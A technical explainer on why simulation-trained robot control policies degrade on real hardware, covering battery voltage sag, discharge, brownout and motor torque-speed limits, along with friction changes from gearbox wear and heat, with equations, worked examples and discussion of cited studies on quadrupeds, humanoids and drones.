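# Battery voltage loss and actuator wear in robots: how hidden hardware changes undermine transferred control policies

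## Transferred policies and the hardware they assume

A robot's control policy is the function that maps its sensor readings, and sometimes their recent history, to motor commands. In many current walking robots, this function is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Most of the trials take place in a physics simulator. The trained network then runs on a physical robot, whose motors, gears and battery never quite match the simulated ones and also change with use. Joints wear, and battery voltage falls as the charge drains and dips whenever the motors draw heavy current. The same commands then produce a different motion, and the policy's inputs often include no measurement of the voltage or wear that caused the change.

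### One control cycle

Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, is a convenient example because *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes every step from sensor readings to torque. The robot has twelve actuators, three per leg, each consisting of a motor with its gearbox, drive electronics and low-level controller. Fifty times a second, the onboard computer assembles the policy's 48 inputs: the body's linear velocity and rate of turn, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the operator's velocity command, the angle and speed of every joint, and the policy's twelve outputs from the previous cycle. The inputs do not include battery voltage or motor temperature.

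From these the policy computes twelve new numbers, one per joint. They are not torques. Each one shifts the angle that the joint should move towards, measured from a default posture, and a low-level controller turns the shifted target into a torque by the proportional-derivative (PD) law:

$$\tau = k_p(\sigma_a a + q_d - q) - k_d \dot{q}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's output, $\sigma_a$ a scaling factor, $q_d$ the default angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the measured joint speed. The controller acts much like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target. Miller and colleagues used a stiffness $k_p$ of 60 newton-metres per radian, a damping $k_d$ of 1.5 and a scaling factor of 0.2. An output of 0.5 therefore moves the target by 0.1 radian, a little under six degrees, and if the joint is at rest in its default position, the controller commands a torque of 6 newton-metres.

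Under this control law, a loaded joint settles short of its target, much as a loaded spring settles short of its rest position. To put a foot in the right place, the policy has to output a target beyond that place. The size of the offset depends on the load, the friction in the joint and whether the motor delivers the torque that the controller commands. The policy learns the offset by trial and error on simulated joints, so the network's weights contain a fairly detailed implicit assumption about the hardware.

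The low-level loop runs much faster than the policy. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) ran the policy at 50 Hz and the PD loop at 1,000 Hz on the Go2, a smaller quadruped made by Unitree, which gave twenty torque updates per policy output. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which describes a collection of robot training environments, reports the same 50 Hz for its policies on real robots, with hardware interfaces that communicate at 500 to 2,000 Hz. The fast loop compensates for some hardware error without the policy's help. If friction rises, the joint lags further behind its target, and the loop increases the torque in response. But the correction is only proportional, and it is limited by the torque the motor can supply. It also depends on the gains. In the humanoid walking experiments of *ECO*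 (2026), a policy could diverge on the real robot unless the researchers tuned $k_p$ and $k_d$ until the joints tracked their targets as they had in simulation.

Some robots have a protective step between policy and motor. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) use software that acts when a joint enters a band close to its mechanical stop, pulling back any target that lies beyond the stop. At the stop itself, the software sets the target to the joint's angle, which removes the spring term pushing into the stop. They ran the same step in simulation, so their policies trained with it.

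### Training in simulation, and transfer

The reasons for training in simulation are mostly practical. In the Stanford lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi notes that simulated data is cheap, fast to produce and safe to collect, that it includes exact values for quantities that are hard to measure on a real robot, and that collecting it does not wear out the robot. Modern simulators run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel. In the Spot training, an episode lasted at most 20 simulated seconds and ended immediately if the body or a leg above the foot touched the ground, after which the simulator reset the robot. An untrained policy falls many times during this process without damaging any hardware.

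Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and running it on a physical robot. In the simplest form, called zero-shot transfer, the policy's weights stay frozen after training. This can work very well. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez et al., 2026) reports zero-shot transfer to a 23.5 kg bicycle robot that balances on one wheel, does front flips and jumps onto a table one metre high. Over fifteen consecutive jumps, the robot's path stayed tightly clustered during the ascent. This is good evidence of repeatability over a short run in a laboratory, with motion-capture cameras supplying the robot's position. It provides little evidence about the same robot after a year of jumping, which the experiment was not designed to test.

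Reinforcement learning in simulation can also produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors, because doing so may be the easiest way to earn reward. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn that such a policy can score very well in simulation but endanger the robot and the people near it when transferred.

### Reality gap and performance gap

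A robot's dynamics are the rule that determines its next state from its present state and command. This rule is usually written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of reaching the next state $s'$ from state $s$ after action $a$. For the robots above, $a$ is a joint target, so $T$ includes everything downstream of the target: the PD loop, the drive electronics, the motor, the gearbox and the battery that powers them. If a half-empty battery can no longer supply the torque that the PD law computes, $T$ changes even though the policy and the limbs' lengths and masses stay the same. Such a change in $T$, whether between training and use or during use, is a dynamics shift.

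Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that people easily run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Its dynamics part is

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[ D\left( T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \right) \right]$$

The gap is the average dissimilarity $D$ between the simulator's distribution over next states and the real one, taken over the states and actions that occur in the real environment $\mathcal{M}_r$. A matching formula covers sensors. Because the average depends on what the robot actually does, the same weak battery can add almost nothing to the gap in one job and a lot in another. A robot that only walks slowly, for example, may never reach the speeds at which low voltage limits its motors.

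The performance gap concerns results. Write $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mathcal{M}$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) \right|$$

In the sum, $T$ is the last time step, $R$ is the reward, and $\mathcal{M}_s$ is the simulated environment. A real dynamics gap may cause almost no performance gap if the policy has margin to spare, for example if it walks equally well on stiff joints and loose ones. But a policy that can barely keep its balance may fall because of a discrepancy too small to change $G_{\text{dyn}}$ much. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, and that the performance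 gap is the one to minimize.

Dao and Fern showed the link between the two gaps by altering a single joint. They tied a spring between the hip and foot of a Go2's right rear leg and ran a simulation-trained policy without changing it. In a typical trial they commanded half a metre per second for four seconds, which should carry the robot two metres. It drifted by more than two metres, and in one sideways direction the policy failed outright. After they fitted a correction to the simulator and retrained the policy, the worst drift was about 0.4 metres. A spring is a cruder alteration than wear, and they deliberately chose a large one. Still, eleven of the twelve joints were unchanged, and the random variation in body mass, joint gains and floor friction used in training did not cover this case.

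### Fixed errors and later changes

The formulas treat $T_{\text{real}}$ as one fixed thing. For a battery-powered machine with gears it is not, and the error of a simulator then has two parts. For any physical parameter $\theta$, such as the friction of a knee, at time $t$ after the first day of use:

$$\theta_{\text{real}}(t) - \theta_{\text{sim}} = \left[\theta_{\text{real}}(0) - \theta_{\text{sim}}\right] + \left[\theta_{\text{real}}(t) - \theta_{\text{real}}(0)\right]$$

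The left-hand bracket is a fixed modelling error that exists from the start, while the right-hand bracket is a change that arises later. Engineers can remove the fixed error by measuring the robot once. Bjelonic and colleagues hang a robot in the air, sweep its joints back and forth for 20 to 60 seconds and search for simulator parameters that reproduce the recorded motion. They fit four values per joint (inertia, damping, friction and a constant offset in the angle) and one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a quadruped with twelve joints. Policies trained in the fitted simulator, without randomizing the dynamics, walked on three quite different quadrupeds.

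That is a very strong result for fixed errors, but it does not address later changes in the hardware. The method assumes that temperature has only a mild effect while the data is being recorded. Bjelonic and colleagues also note that one set of fitted parameters works for different units of ANYmal, a 53 kg quadruped, but that hardware wear and firmware differences may leave small residual gaps. The gaps may well be small for the robots they tested, but a fit made on one day does not show how long it will remain accurate.

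Shi draws a different distinction, between a simulator with wrong parameter values and one that omits an effect altogether. An omitted effect can fall on both sides of the division by time. One example is voltage sag, the temporary fall in a battery's terminal voltage while current is drawn. A simulator without a battery model is wrong from the first day, but how much the omission matters at a given moment probably depends on the charge left in the pack, which falls as the robot runs. Miller and colleagues saw a similar problem when their policies struggled to swing Spot's legs through fast enough as it accelerated to 4 metres per second. They attributed this to power distribution limits that their simulation left out. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely include batteries because the voltage depends on the load and on the battery's temperature, age and history.

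The later changes happen at very different speeds, and voltage sag is the fastest. When the bicycle robot of Bokser and colleagues jumps onto a table, it draws up to 4.5 kilowatts in a burst of about a quarter of a second, during which a 50 Hz policy makes about a dozen decisions. The voltage sags by as much as 20 volts, about a third of the pack's 58.8-volt maximum, and is lowest just before lift-off, when power demand peaks. Seconds later, the impact of landing drives the motors as generators and the voltage spikes.

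Batteries discharge and motors heat up over minutes to hours. Bjelonic and colleagues report that ANYmal has a 907 watt-hour battery and a cost of transport of 1.27, which is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. At a walking pace of one metre per second, the robot would draw roughly 660 watts and run for a little over 80 minutes per charge, if that cost of transport holds at this speed and the whole charge is usable. In that time the policy outputs about a quarter of a million actions, while the available voltage falls and the motors warm up.

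Wear and battery ageing take weeks to years, depending largely on how hard the robot works. Roboticists take wear seriously even in short experiments. Bjelonic and colleagues penalized hard footfalls in training partly to spare the gears, and they kept abrupt test motions off their larger robots for fear of wearing the transmissions. Meeting short-term power demands can also shorten a battery's life. Bokser and colleagues accepted this when they loosened the discharge limits in their battery's protection firmware to get enough power for the jumps.

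How quickly the hardware changes determines which remedies are possible. The fitting procedure of Bjelonic and colleagues needs under a minute of recorded motion per sequence but 10 to 24 hours of computation, and a new policy must then be trained. That is fast enough for a gearbox that loosens over a season, but too slow for a battery that empties in an hour and a half, because someone will have recharged the pack before the fit is ready. A voltage sag that lasts a quarter of a second can be handled only by a method already running on the robot.

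### What "safe" means here

Safety has a narrow sense in this subject: the robot stays within stated limits. It does not fall, it does not hit things, its joints stay inside their range, and its forces and motor currents stay below set values. Bokser and colleagues write the requirement in a standard form. Alongside the reward they define cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, one for each limit, and require

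$$c_i(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } t$$

A constraint function might be the joint's torque minus the maximum allowed torque, which is positive exactly when the robot exceeds the limit. During training, the episode ends at the first violation, so the policy loses all the reward it would have earned afterward.

This condition applies at every $t$, whereas performance is an average. Suppose a successful walk earns 100 points and a walk that ends in a fall earns 50. One fall in a hundred walks lowers the mean from 100 to 99.5, a performance gap that few people would notice, even though a 50 kg machine has fallen. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly note that two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways.

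Whether a policy meets the constraints also depends on the dynamics, because $T$ determines which states the robot reaches. If a policy never breaks a limit in a million simulated episodes, that shows only that it stays within the limits under $T_{\text{sim}}$ and the sampled conditions. The limits also have to suit the place where the robot operates. A two-metre drift, like that of the Go2 with the spring on its leg, might not break any limit in an empty hall but very likely would next to a staircase.

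## How battery voltage limits a motor

Discharge and voltage sag both affect a robot's dynamics by lowering the voltage that the drive electronics can apply to a motor. The effect on torque depends on how fast the motor is turning and how the electronics control it. Losing a quarter of the supply voltage can leave a joint's torque unchanged or reduce it to zero.

### The battery as a source with a resistor

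The usual circuit model of a battery is an ideal voltage source in series with a resistor:

$$V = V_{oc} - I R_b$$

Here $V$ is the terminal voltage, which the motors receive, and $I$ is the current flowing out of the pack. The open-circuit voltage $V_{oc}$ is the voltage a meter would read across the pack with no load connected. It falls as the battery drains, from about 4.2 volts in a full lithium-ion cell to roughly 3 volts in an empty one. The product $I R_b$ is the voltage sag.

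The bicycle robot's 20-volt sag at 4.5 kilowatts during its jump gives a rough estimate of $R_b$. If the pack started near full charge, it was supplying about 116 amperes, which implies a resistance of roughly 0.17 ohm, including wiring. A resistance this small has a negligible effect when a robot stands still and draws a few amperes.

Internal resistance rises as a cell ages, and it rises sharply in the cold, so the same jump will make the battery voltage sag further on a winter morning or in the robot's third year. Moderate warmth usually lowers the resistance of lithium-ion cells. *Accurate Control under Voltage Drop for Rotor Drones* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the voltage drop in long flights to heating that raises the internal resistance, but it offers no measurement of this. Falling charge is a simpler explanation for a slow decline over a flight.

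A single resistor also gets the timing wrong, because it makes the voltage respond to current instantly. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, fitted a more detailed model to the battery of a 38-gram drone, the Crazyflie Brushless. They needed one term for the accumulated load, which represents discharge, and three for sag, with time constants of 0.02, 0.1 and 6 seconds. Another term adds sag while the load exceeds its recent average. On flights held out of the fit, this last term cut the typical voltage error from 50 to 32 millivolts and roughly halved the large errors at high load. Because of the 6-second term, the voltage keeps falling for some time after the load levels off. A resistance fitted to a quarter-second jump will therefore probably underestimate the sag in a ten-second climb.

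### Torque at a given speed

A spinning motor generates a voltage of its own, the back-EMF, which opposes the applied voltage and grows in proportion to speed. Only the remainder pushes current through the windings. For an applied voltage $v$, a winding resistance $R$, a current $i$ and a speed $\omega$:

$$v = iR + k\omega, \qquad \tau = k i$$

The same constant $k$ appears in both equations because energy is conserved, so the electrical power that goes into the back-EMF, $i k \omega$, must equal the mechanical power $\tau\omega$. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, a technical note on the simulator's motors, derives these relations for brushed motors and also applies them to brushless ones, whose electronics reduce to an equivalent circuit. Solving for torque gives $\tau = k(v - k\omega)/R$.

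The drive electronics also cap the current at some $i_{\max}$, to protect the windings from overheating. The most torque that a motor can produce in its direction of rotation is then the smaller of two quantities:

$$\tau_{\text{avail}} = \min\left(k\, i_{\max},\; \frac{k(V - k\omega)}{R}\right)$$

A motor's torque-speed limit depends on battery voltage. A motor with $k = 0.1$ in SI units, $R = 0.2$ ohm and a current limit of 60 amperes can deliver at most 6 newton-metres. At 300 radians per second, its back-EMF is 30 volts. With 48 volts at the battery terminals, the remaining 18 volts could drive 90 amperes through the windings, so the current limit applies first and the motor can still deliver its full 6 newton-metres. With 36 volts, only 6 volts remain, which limits the current to 30 amperes and the torque to 3 newton-metres. At standstill there is no back-EMF, so either voltage could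 drive far more than 60 amperes.

| Motor speed (rad/s) | Available torque at 48 V (N·m) | Available torque at 36 V (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 240 | 6 | 6 |
| 300 | 6 | 3 |
| 360 | 6 | 0 |
| 420 | 3 | 0 |

A 25% loss of voltage does not change the available torque at rest, but it halves the torque at a motor speed of 300 radians per second and removes it at 360. With a 10:1 gearbox, a motor speed of 300 radians per second gives a joint speed of 30, which a leg reaches in a jump or a fast swing but not while standing.

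The stall torque of a motor without a current cap is $kV/R$, so it is proportional to battery voltage. Aljalbout and colleagues write that motor torque "scales directly" with voltage, but this is wrong at low speed for a motor with a current cap, because the cap limits the torque and the battery has more voltage than the motor needs. Near top speed, torque falls by a larger percentage than voltage. The example motor needs 42 volts for full torque at 300 radians per second, and a 14% drop to 36 volts halves that torque. A low battery may therefore go unnoticed in a standing or slow-walking test, even with a heavy payload.

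A simulator can miss this effect even if it limits motor torque. *OmniXtreme* (2026), which trains humanoids for very dynamic motion, identifies the standard practice of clipping torque at a fixed value as a major source of transfer error because it ignores back-EMF. For the example motor, a fixed clip at 6 newton-metres would be correct up to 360 radians per second on 48 volts, but only up to 240 on 36 volts. A policy trained with such a clip can come to rely on torque at speeds where the real motor cannot produce any.

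Braking needs a separate treatment. In the formula above, the back-EMF helps a motor to brake, so battery voltage would hardly limit braking at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VRA*, a study of which joint accelerations a given voltage can produce, add the winding inductance $L$ that the simple formula omits. Their condition for a brushless motor is

$$\sqrt{(p\omega L i)^2 + (R i + p\omega\varphi)^2} \le V$$

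where $\omega$ is the joint speed, $p$ converts it to electrical speed, and $\varphi$ is a constant of the magnets, so that $p\omega\varphi$ is the back-EMF. The first term grows with both speed and current, whichever way the current flows. Hard braking at high speed therefore uses up voltage too. The achievable deceleration is weakest when the joint is moving fastest, and it increases as the joint slows down.

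This matters for safety because many controllers assume a constant deceleration when they calculate how late a joint can start braking before its end stop. In hardware tests on single actuators and a wheel-legged quadruped, Zhang and colleagues found that commands that ignored the voltage limit could cause vibration or task failure near the joint limits. Near top speed the current is close to zero, so their condition reduces to $p\omega\varphi \le V$. The highest speed a joint can reach is then proportional to the available voltage, as in the simple formula.

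### Current control and voltage drive

The torque-speed limit is the maximum torque a motor can produce at each speed. A falling voltage may also change the output below that limit, depending on the drive. The drive connects the motor to the battery in rapid pulses, so the average voltage at the motor is $uV$, where the duty $u$ is the fraction of time the motor is connected.

Most robot leg and arm joints use current control. The drive measures the motor current many thousands of times a second and adjusts the duty until the current produces the commanded torque. Suppose the example motor must deliver 3 newton-metres at 300 radians per second, which takes 36 volts. On a 48-volt battery the duty is 75%. As the battery drains, the duty rises and the torque stays the same until the battery reaches 36 volts and the duty reaches 100%. Below 36 volts the torque falls because the drive cannot raise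 the duty any further. The policy is therefore controlling a joint that behaves normally for most of a discharge and then fails to produce the commanded torque, but only in fast motions.

Liu and colleagues point out that the speed controllers on most drones run open loop, applying a duty without checking the resulting rotor speed. Since the motor's voltage is $uV$, any fall in $V$ immediately reduces the output at every speed. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes the motor commands on that drone as proportional to motor voltage, but its model assigns each command one steady rotor speed, with no term for the battery. The model predicted short manoeuvres well enough to train a policy that does backflips, but for a given command it would predict the same thrust with a full battery as with a nearly empty one.

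Bench measurements show how large the omission is. For *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a thesis on drone flight in wind, the experimenter bolted a Crazyflie Brushless to a thrust stand and powered it from a laboratory supply at fixed voltages between 2.7 and 4.1 volts. At each voltage the motor ran through a series of commands, a second apiece, while the stand recorded rotor speed and force. Thrust rose with the square of rotor speed, and supply voltage made no difference to that relation. But the rotor speed at a given command depended strongly on the voltage. The fitted formula for rotor speed $\eta$ is

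$$\eta = 0.3637\,(V + 0.5535)\,(\text{PWM} - 4673)^{2/3}$$

where PWM is the motor command, a 16-bit number that sets the duty. The fit accounts for about 98% of the variance. At a fixed command, thrust is then proportional to $(V + 0.55)^2$, and going from 4.1 to 2.7 volts, a third less voltage, halves it.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues fitted a similar relation to the same type of drone, with rotor speed proportional to $(uV)^{0.802}$. Combined with the thrust curve that Gräfe and colleagues measured, this relation implies that a 10% fall in voltage reduces thrust by about 14% at a medium command, compared with 17% by the thesis's formula. In both fits, thrust falls more than in proportion to voltage. The difference between them is not surprising, because they use different equations and test conditions.

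As battery voltage falls, a drone loses a larger share of its spare thrust than of its maximum thrust. With all four motors at full duty, the same two fits give a maximum thrust of about 1.03 newtons at 4.0 volts and 0.78 newtons at 3.2 volts, a drop of about a quarter. One of the test manoeuvres of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, a circle of one metre radius at 4.08 metres per second, requires 0.73 newtons before drag and steering corrections. That leaves 0.30 newtons for drag and corrections at the higher voltage and 0.05 at the lower, a drop of more than four fifths. The same four motors also provide both lift and steering. When a sharp turn requires more than full duty from one of them, the firmware subtracts the excess from all four, which keeps most of the turning effort but reduces lift. A drone on a weak battery may therefore lose height in a turn that it flew level a few minutes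 earlier.

Liu and colleagues flew a drone with four coaxial pairs of rotors around a circuit for more than 280 seconds, and under the basic controller it gradually descended as the battery drained. That controller had no integral term, which accumulates past error, so missing lift produced a standing height error, just as a loaded joint settles short of its target. With their vertical gain of 7.84, a lift deficit of 10% of the drone's weight produces an error of about 12 centimetres. The root-mean-square height error over the flight was 74 centimetres, but this also includes the effect of the stacked rotors reducing each other's lift from the start, which the controller did not correct for either.

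Many flight controllers now measure the battery voltage and raise the duty to compensate when it falls. The drone then behaves more like a current-controlled joint, because the compensation hides the voltage drop until a motor reaches full duty.

### Constant power and brownout

As the battery's voltage falls, it must supply more current to keep the motor's output steady. At 3 newton-metres and 300 radians per second, the example motor takes 30 amperes at 36 volts, or 1,080 watts. Ignoring losses in the drive, supplying that power takes 22.5 amperes from the battery at 48 volts and 30 amperes at 36 volts. The power supplies for the robot's computers also draw more current when their input voltage falls, which adds to the load on the battery.

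More current means more sag, which means more current again. For a load that demands a constant power $P$, the circuit model gives

$$P = (V_{oc} - I R_b)\, I \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = \frac{V_{oc} - \sqrt{V_{oc}^2 - 4 R_b P}}{2 R_b}$$

The expression under the square root cannot be negative, so the battery can deliver at most $V_{oc}^2 / 4R_b$. Consider a 2-kilowatt load on a pack with an open-circuit voltage of 50 volts and a resistance of 0.15 ohm. The current settles at 46 amperes and the terminal voltage at 43 volts. When the open-circuit voltage has drained to 44 volts, the same load draws 56 amperes and the terminal voltage is below 36 volts. A 12% fall in open-circuit voltage has therefore caused a 17% fall in terminal voltage. If age or cold then raises the resistance to 0.25 ohm, the equation has no solution, because the pack can deliver at most 1,936 watts. A demand for 2,000 watts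 pulls the voltage down until something in the robot stops working.

Sometimes the motors reach full duty, so their torque falls and they demand less power. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) includes this feedback in its predictions of a drone's flight. The terminal voltage sets the highest rotor speed, the rotors' demand sets the current, and the current sets the terminal voltage. A motor on a fixed duty draws less power from the outset, because it slows down as the voltage falls. Current control and voltage compensation keep the motion accurate for longer, but they prevent this drop in demand over most of the range and so load the battery most when it is weakest.

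In other cases the electronics fail first. A processor or motor drive needs a minimum supply voltage, and if the terminal voltage drops below it, even for a few milliseconds, the device may reset or shut down, which is called a brownout. A robot that reaches the torque-speed limit still has a working policy that can take a recovery step, but after a brownout the policy may have stopped running and the joints may have no current. A robot falls in about a second, and its computer usually takes longer to restart.

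Humanoids are particularly prone to voltage drops. Hawkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*, explains that walking, balancing and lifting load many actuators at once, so power peaks are high relative to the average and arrive quickly. Designers also want a long running time from a pack that fits inside the torso, so they tend to choose cells that store a lot of energy, but such a pack may not hold its voltage during the peaks. Software can cap the whole robot's power, or the policy can be trained to avoid the peaks. A recent humanoid project tried the second approach on a task with a severe peak at the start.

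### A humanoid on monkey bars

Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained EngineAI's PM-01 humanoid to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along them and jump down again. The robot had steel hooks in place of hands and a laser scanner on its head to locate the bars. In early attempts, jumping drew enough current to brown out the robot.

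They responded by giving all the simulated joints one shared battery. At each simulation step, the model adds up the magnitudes of all the joint torques, $S_t = \sum_j |\tau_{j,t}|$, and moves the voltage towards a value that falls as the sum rises:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \frac{\Delta t}{T_{\text{rec}}}\left(\text{clip}\left(V_{\text{nom}} - k_{\text{sag}} S_t,\; V_{\min},\; V_{\text{nom}}\right) - V_t\right)$$

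The nominal voltage $V_{\text{nom}}$ is 51 volts and the floor $V_{\min}$ is 30 volts. The sag coefficient $k_{\text{sag}}$ is 0.0375 volts per newton-metre, and the time constant $T_{\text{rec}}$ is 0.1 seconds. If the summed torque suddenly rises from zero to 400 newton-metres, the voltage falls toward 36 volts, reaching about 41.5 volts after 0.1 seconds. Ongan and colleagues derived these values from the motors' torque constants and the battery's internal resistance, then tuned them until the simulated voltage matched recordings of real jumps.

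The voltage feeds back into the motors through the ratio $\nu_t = V_t / V_{\text{nom}}$, which multiplies each motor's stall torque and its no-load speed, the speed at which back-EMF uses up the whole supply:

$$\tau^{\text{sat}}_t = \nu_{t-1}\,\tau^{\text{sat}}, \qquad \dot q^{\max}_t = \nu_{t-1}\,\dot q^{\max}$$

Both scalings follow from the motor equation, where stall torque is $kV/R$ and no-load speed is $V/k$. A separate torque cap is applied afterwards, so a slow joint keeps its full torque during a sag, as in the worked example. Because the joints share a battery, a hard push with the legs also slows the arms. The reward included a penalty that grew as the voltage fell below 40 volts. The simulated voltage was used only during training, by the specialist policies that taught the final policy and by the network that estimated future reward. The final policy, which ran on the robot,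 did not take voltage as an input.

On the real robot, the estimated total mechanical power of the joints peaked at 2.11 kilowatts during the jump, and the battery voltage fell to 34.7 volts. Under the model's scaling, each motor had 68% of its nominal stall torque and no-load speed at the moment of greatest demand. The voltage was well below the 40-volt threshold, so the penalty did not act as a hard limit, and the policy incurred some penalty to reach the bar. No brownout occurred in any hardware trial with the penalty. The robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials on three ladders. The one failure came after a successful jump, when a hook did not advance to the next bar.

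This is fairly persuasive evidence about brownouts, because the cause is well understood, the remedy acts on it directly, and the jump went from shutting the robot down to never doing so. The 14 completed trials are much weaker evidence about the battery model. The same training included a model of motor heating, simulated scanner noise and random variation in masses, friction and control gains, and no trial compared the finished policy with an otherwise identical one trained without the battery model. Training also added the sag model and the penalty together. The policy may have needed realistic torque limits to jump properly, or discouraging large total torque may have been enough on its own. Training a policy with the penalty but full-strength motors would help to separate the two effects.

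The equation is limited because it uses torque as a stand-in for the current drawn from the battery. The example motor takes 60 amperes to produce 6 newton-metres at any speed. At standstill, this requires 12 volts, or 720 watts, and draws 15 amperes from a 48-volt battery. At 300 radians per second, it requires 42 volts, or 2,520 watts, and draws 52.5 amperes, although the summed torque is the same. A coefficient tuned on jumps will tend to exaggerate the sag when a robot hangs still under load. The equation also lowers the voltage during braking, when a real motor can return current to the battery and raise its voltage. The approximation is still common. BAM, a software package for simulating servo motors, also subtracts a multiple of the summed torque from the supply voltage. It applies a floor and a separate current cap, but its formula has no time lag.

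The nominal voltage in the humanoid's model is also fixed at 51 volts, so the simulated pack's voltage sags under load but doesn't fall as the battery drains. Ongan and colleagues varied the sag coefficient between 0.5 and 1.5 times its value and randomly reduced the motors' torque and speed limits by up to 20%, which may cover part of a discharge. But a pack that starts the jump several volts lower is closer to the voltage at which the electronics reset, and reducing the motor limits in simulation does not reproduce that.

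## How wear and heat change a joint

Gearbox wear lasts until somebody services the joint, unlike battery voltage loss, which recharging reverses. Heat can change a gearbox's friction as much as wear does, but the friction returns to normal as the gearbox cools. Engineers have long measured these effects on industrial arms, whose owners need to know when to service a joint. The same physics applies to robot legs and hands, although the size of each effect may differ.

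### A friction law

Friction in a joint comes from gear teeth and bearings that rub together and from the lubricant that shears between them. Fabris, Scalera and colleagues (2026), in *Static and Dynamic Friction Models for Robotic Manipulators*, describe it as one of the hardest influences on a robot's motion to predict, and no single model suits every situation. A common choice gives the friction torque at a steady joint speed $\dot q$ as

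$$F(\dot q) = \left[F_c + (F_s - F_c)\, e^{-|\dot q / v_s|^{\alpha}}\right] \text{sign}(\dot q) + F_v\, \dot q$$

The Coulomb term $F_c$ opposes motion equally at every speed. The viscous term $F_v \dot q$ grows with speed because the lubricant resists being sheared. The remaining term describes the extra friction at low speeds. To start moving, a joint must overcome the static friction $F_s$, which is larger than $F_c$ because the lubricant has not yet formed a film that holds the surfaces apart. The extra friction decreases as the joint speeds up, at a rate set by the speed $v_s$ and the exponent $\alpha$.

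Static friction determines how far from its target a joint can come to rest. With Spot's stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian, the controller needs an error of 0.05 radian, about three degrees, to overcome a static friction of 3 newton-metres, so the joint can stop anywhere within that distance of its target. The low-speed term can also make slow motion jerky, because friction drops once the joint breaks free. The joint then jumps forward, slows and sticks again. Viscous friction adds to the controller's damping. With Spot's damping gain of 1.5 and an $F_v$ of 1, the total is 2.5. Halving $F_v$ reduces the total to 2, which makes the leg overshoot its targets more.

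Wear mainly alters the contact terms, $F_c$, $F_s$ and $v_s$. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics*, compare its effect to that of a heavier load, because both change how the microscopic high points of the two surfaces meet. Friction can also fall with use. New gear teeth polish each other during their first hours, and a gear that loosens and loses its preload, the built-in pressure between its teeth, turns more easily. Old lubricant can dry out or fill with metal particles, which also changes the viscous term.

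Heat most directly affects the viscous term. In *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a temperature difference of 50 K changed friction parameters by 40 to 60%. The grease in their own test gearbox is pasty at room temperature and thins as it warms. Warming also affects the contact terms, and Bauer and colleagues fit each of $F_c$, $F_s$, $v_s$ and $F_v$ as a quadratic function of temperature. Thinner lubricant separates the surfaces less well, so a warm joint can have less friction at high speed and more at low speed.

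### Telling wear from a warm-up

Suppose that a new, cold joint has $F_c = 2$ and $F_s = 3$ newton-metres, $F_v = 1$, $v_s = 0.1$ radian per second and $\alpha = 1$. Let a warm-up halve $F_v$, and let wear raise $F_c$ and $F_s$ by a quarter. These values are invented, and they ignore the effect of heat on the contact terms, but they show the difficulty:

| Joint speed (rad/s) | Friction when new and cold (N·m) | New and warm (N·m) | Worn and warm (N·m) |
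|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

At 1 radian per second, the worn joint on a warm afternoon has the same friction as the new joint on a cold morning, so an engineer who measured only at that speed would miss the wear. At 3 radians per second, the warm, worn joint has less friction than the cold, new one. The wear shows up clearly only at low speed, where viscous friction adds little.

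In real robot joints, a rise in friction by itself is poor evidence of wear, because temperature and load also change friction. In *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014) studied friction at constant speeds during accelerated wear tests, which run a joint hard to produce years of normal wear in months. They found that uncertainty about temperature and load had a larger effect on friction than wear did. In an earlier thesis, *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, Bittencourt made the weaker claim that the effects of load and temperature are "comparable" to those of wear.

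The effects of wear and heat can still be separated. Bittencourt and Axelsson fitted a friction model with terms for speed, load, temperature and wear, chose the most informative test speeds, and estimated the wear that best explained the data. The method gave reliable estimates in three case studies on real data, even though the temperature and load were uncertain. Bittencourt's later thesis, *Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, also reports that wear can be clearly distinguished from the other influences. This is good evidence that friction data contains enough information to isolate wear, but the estimate requires a model of the joint and data from dedicated test motions.

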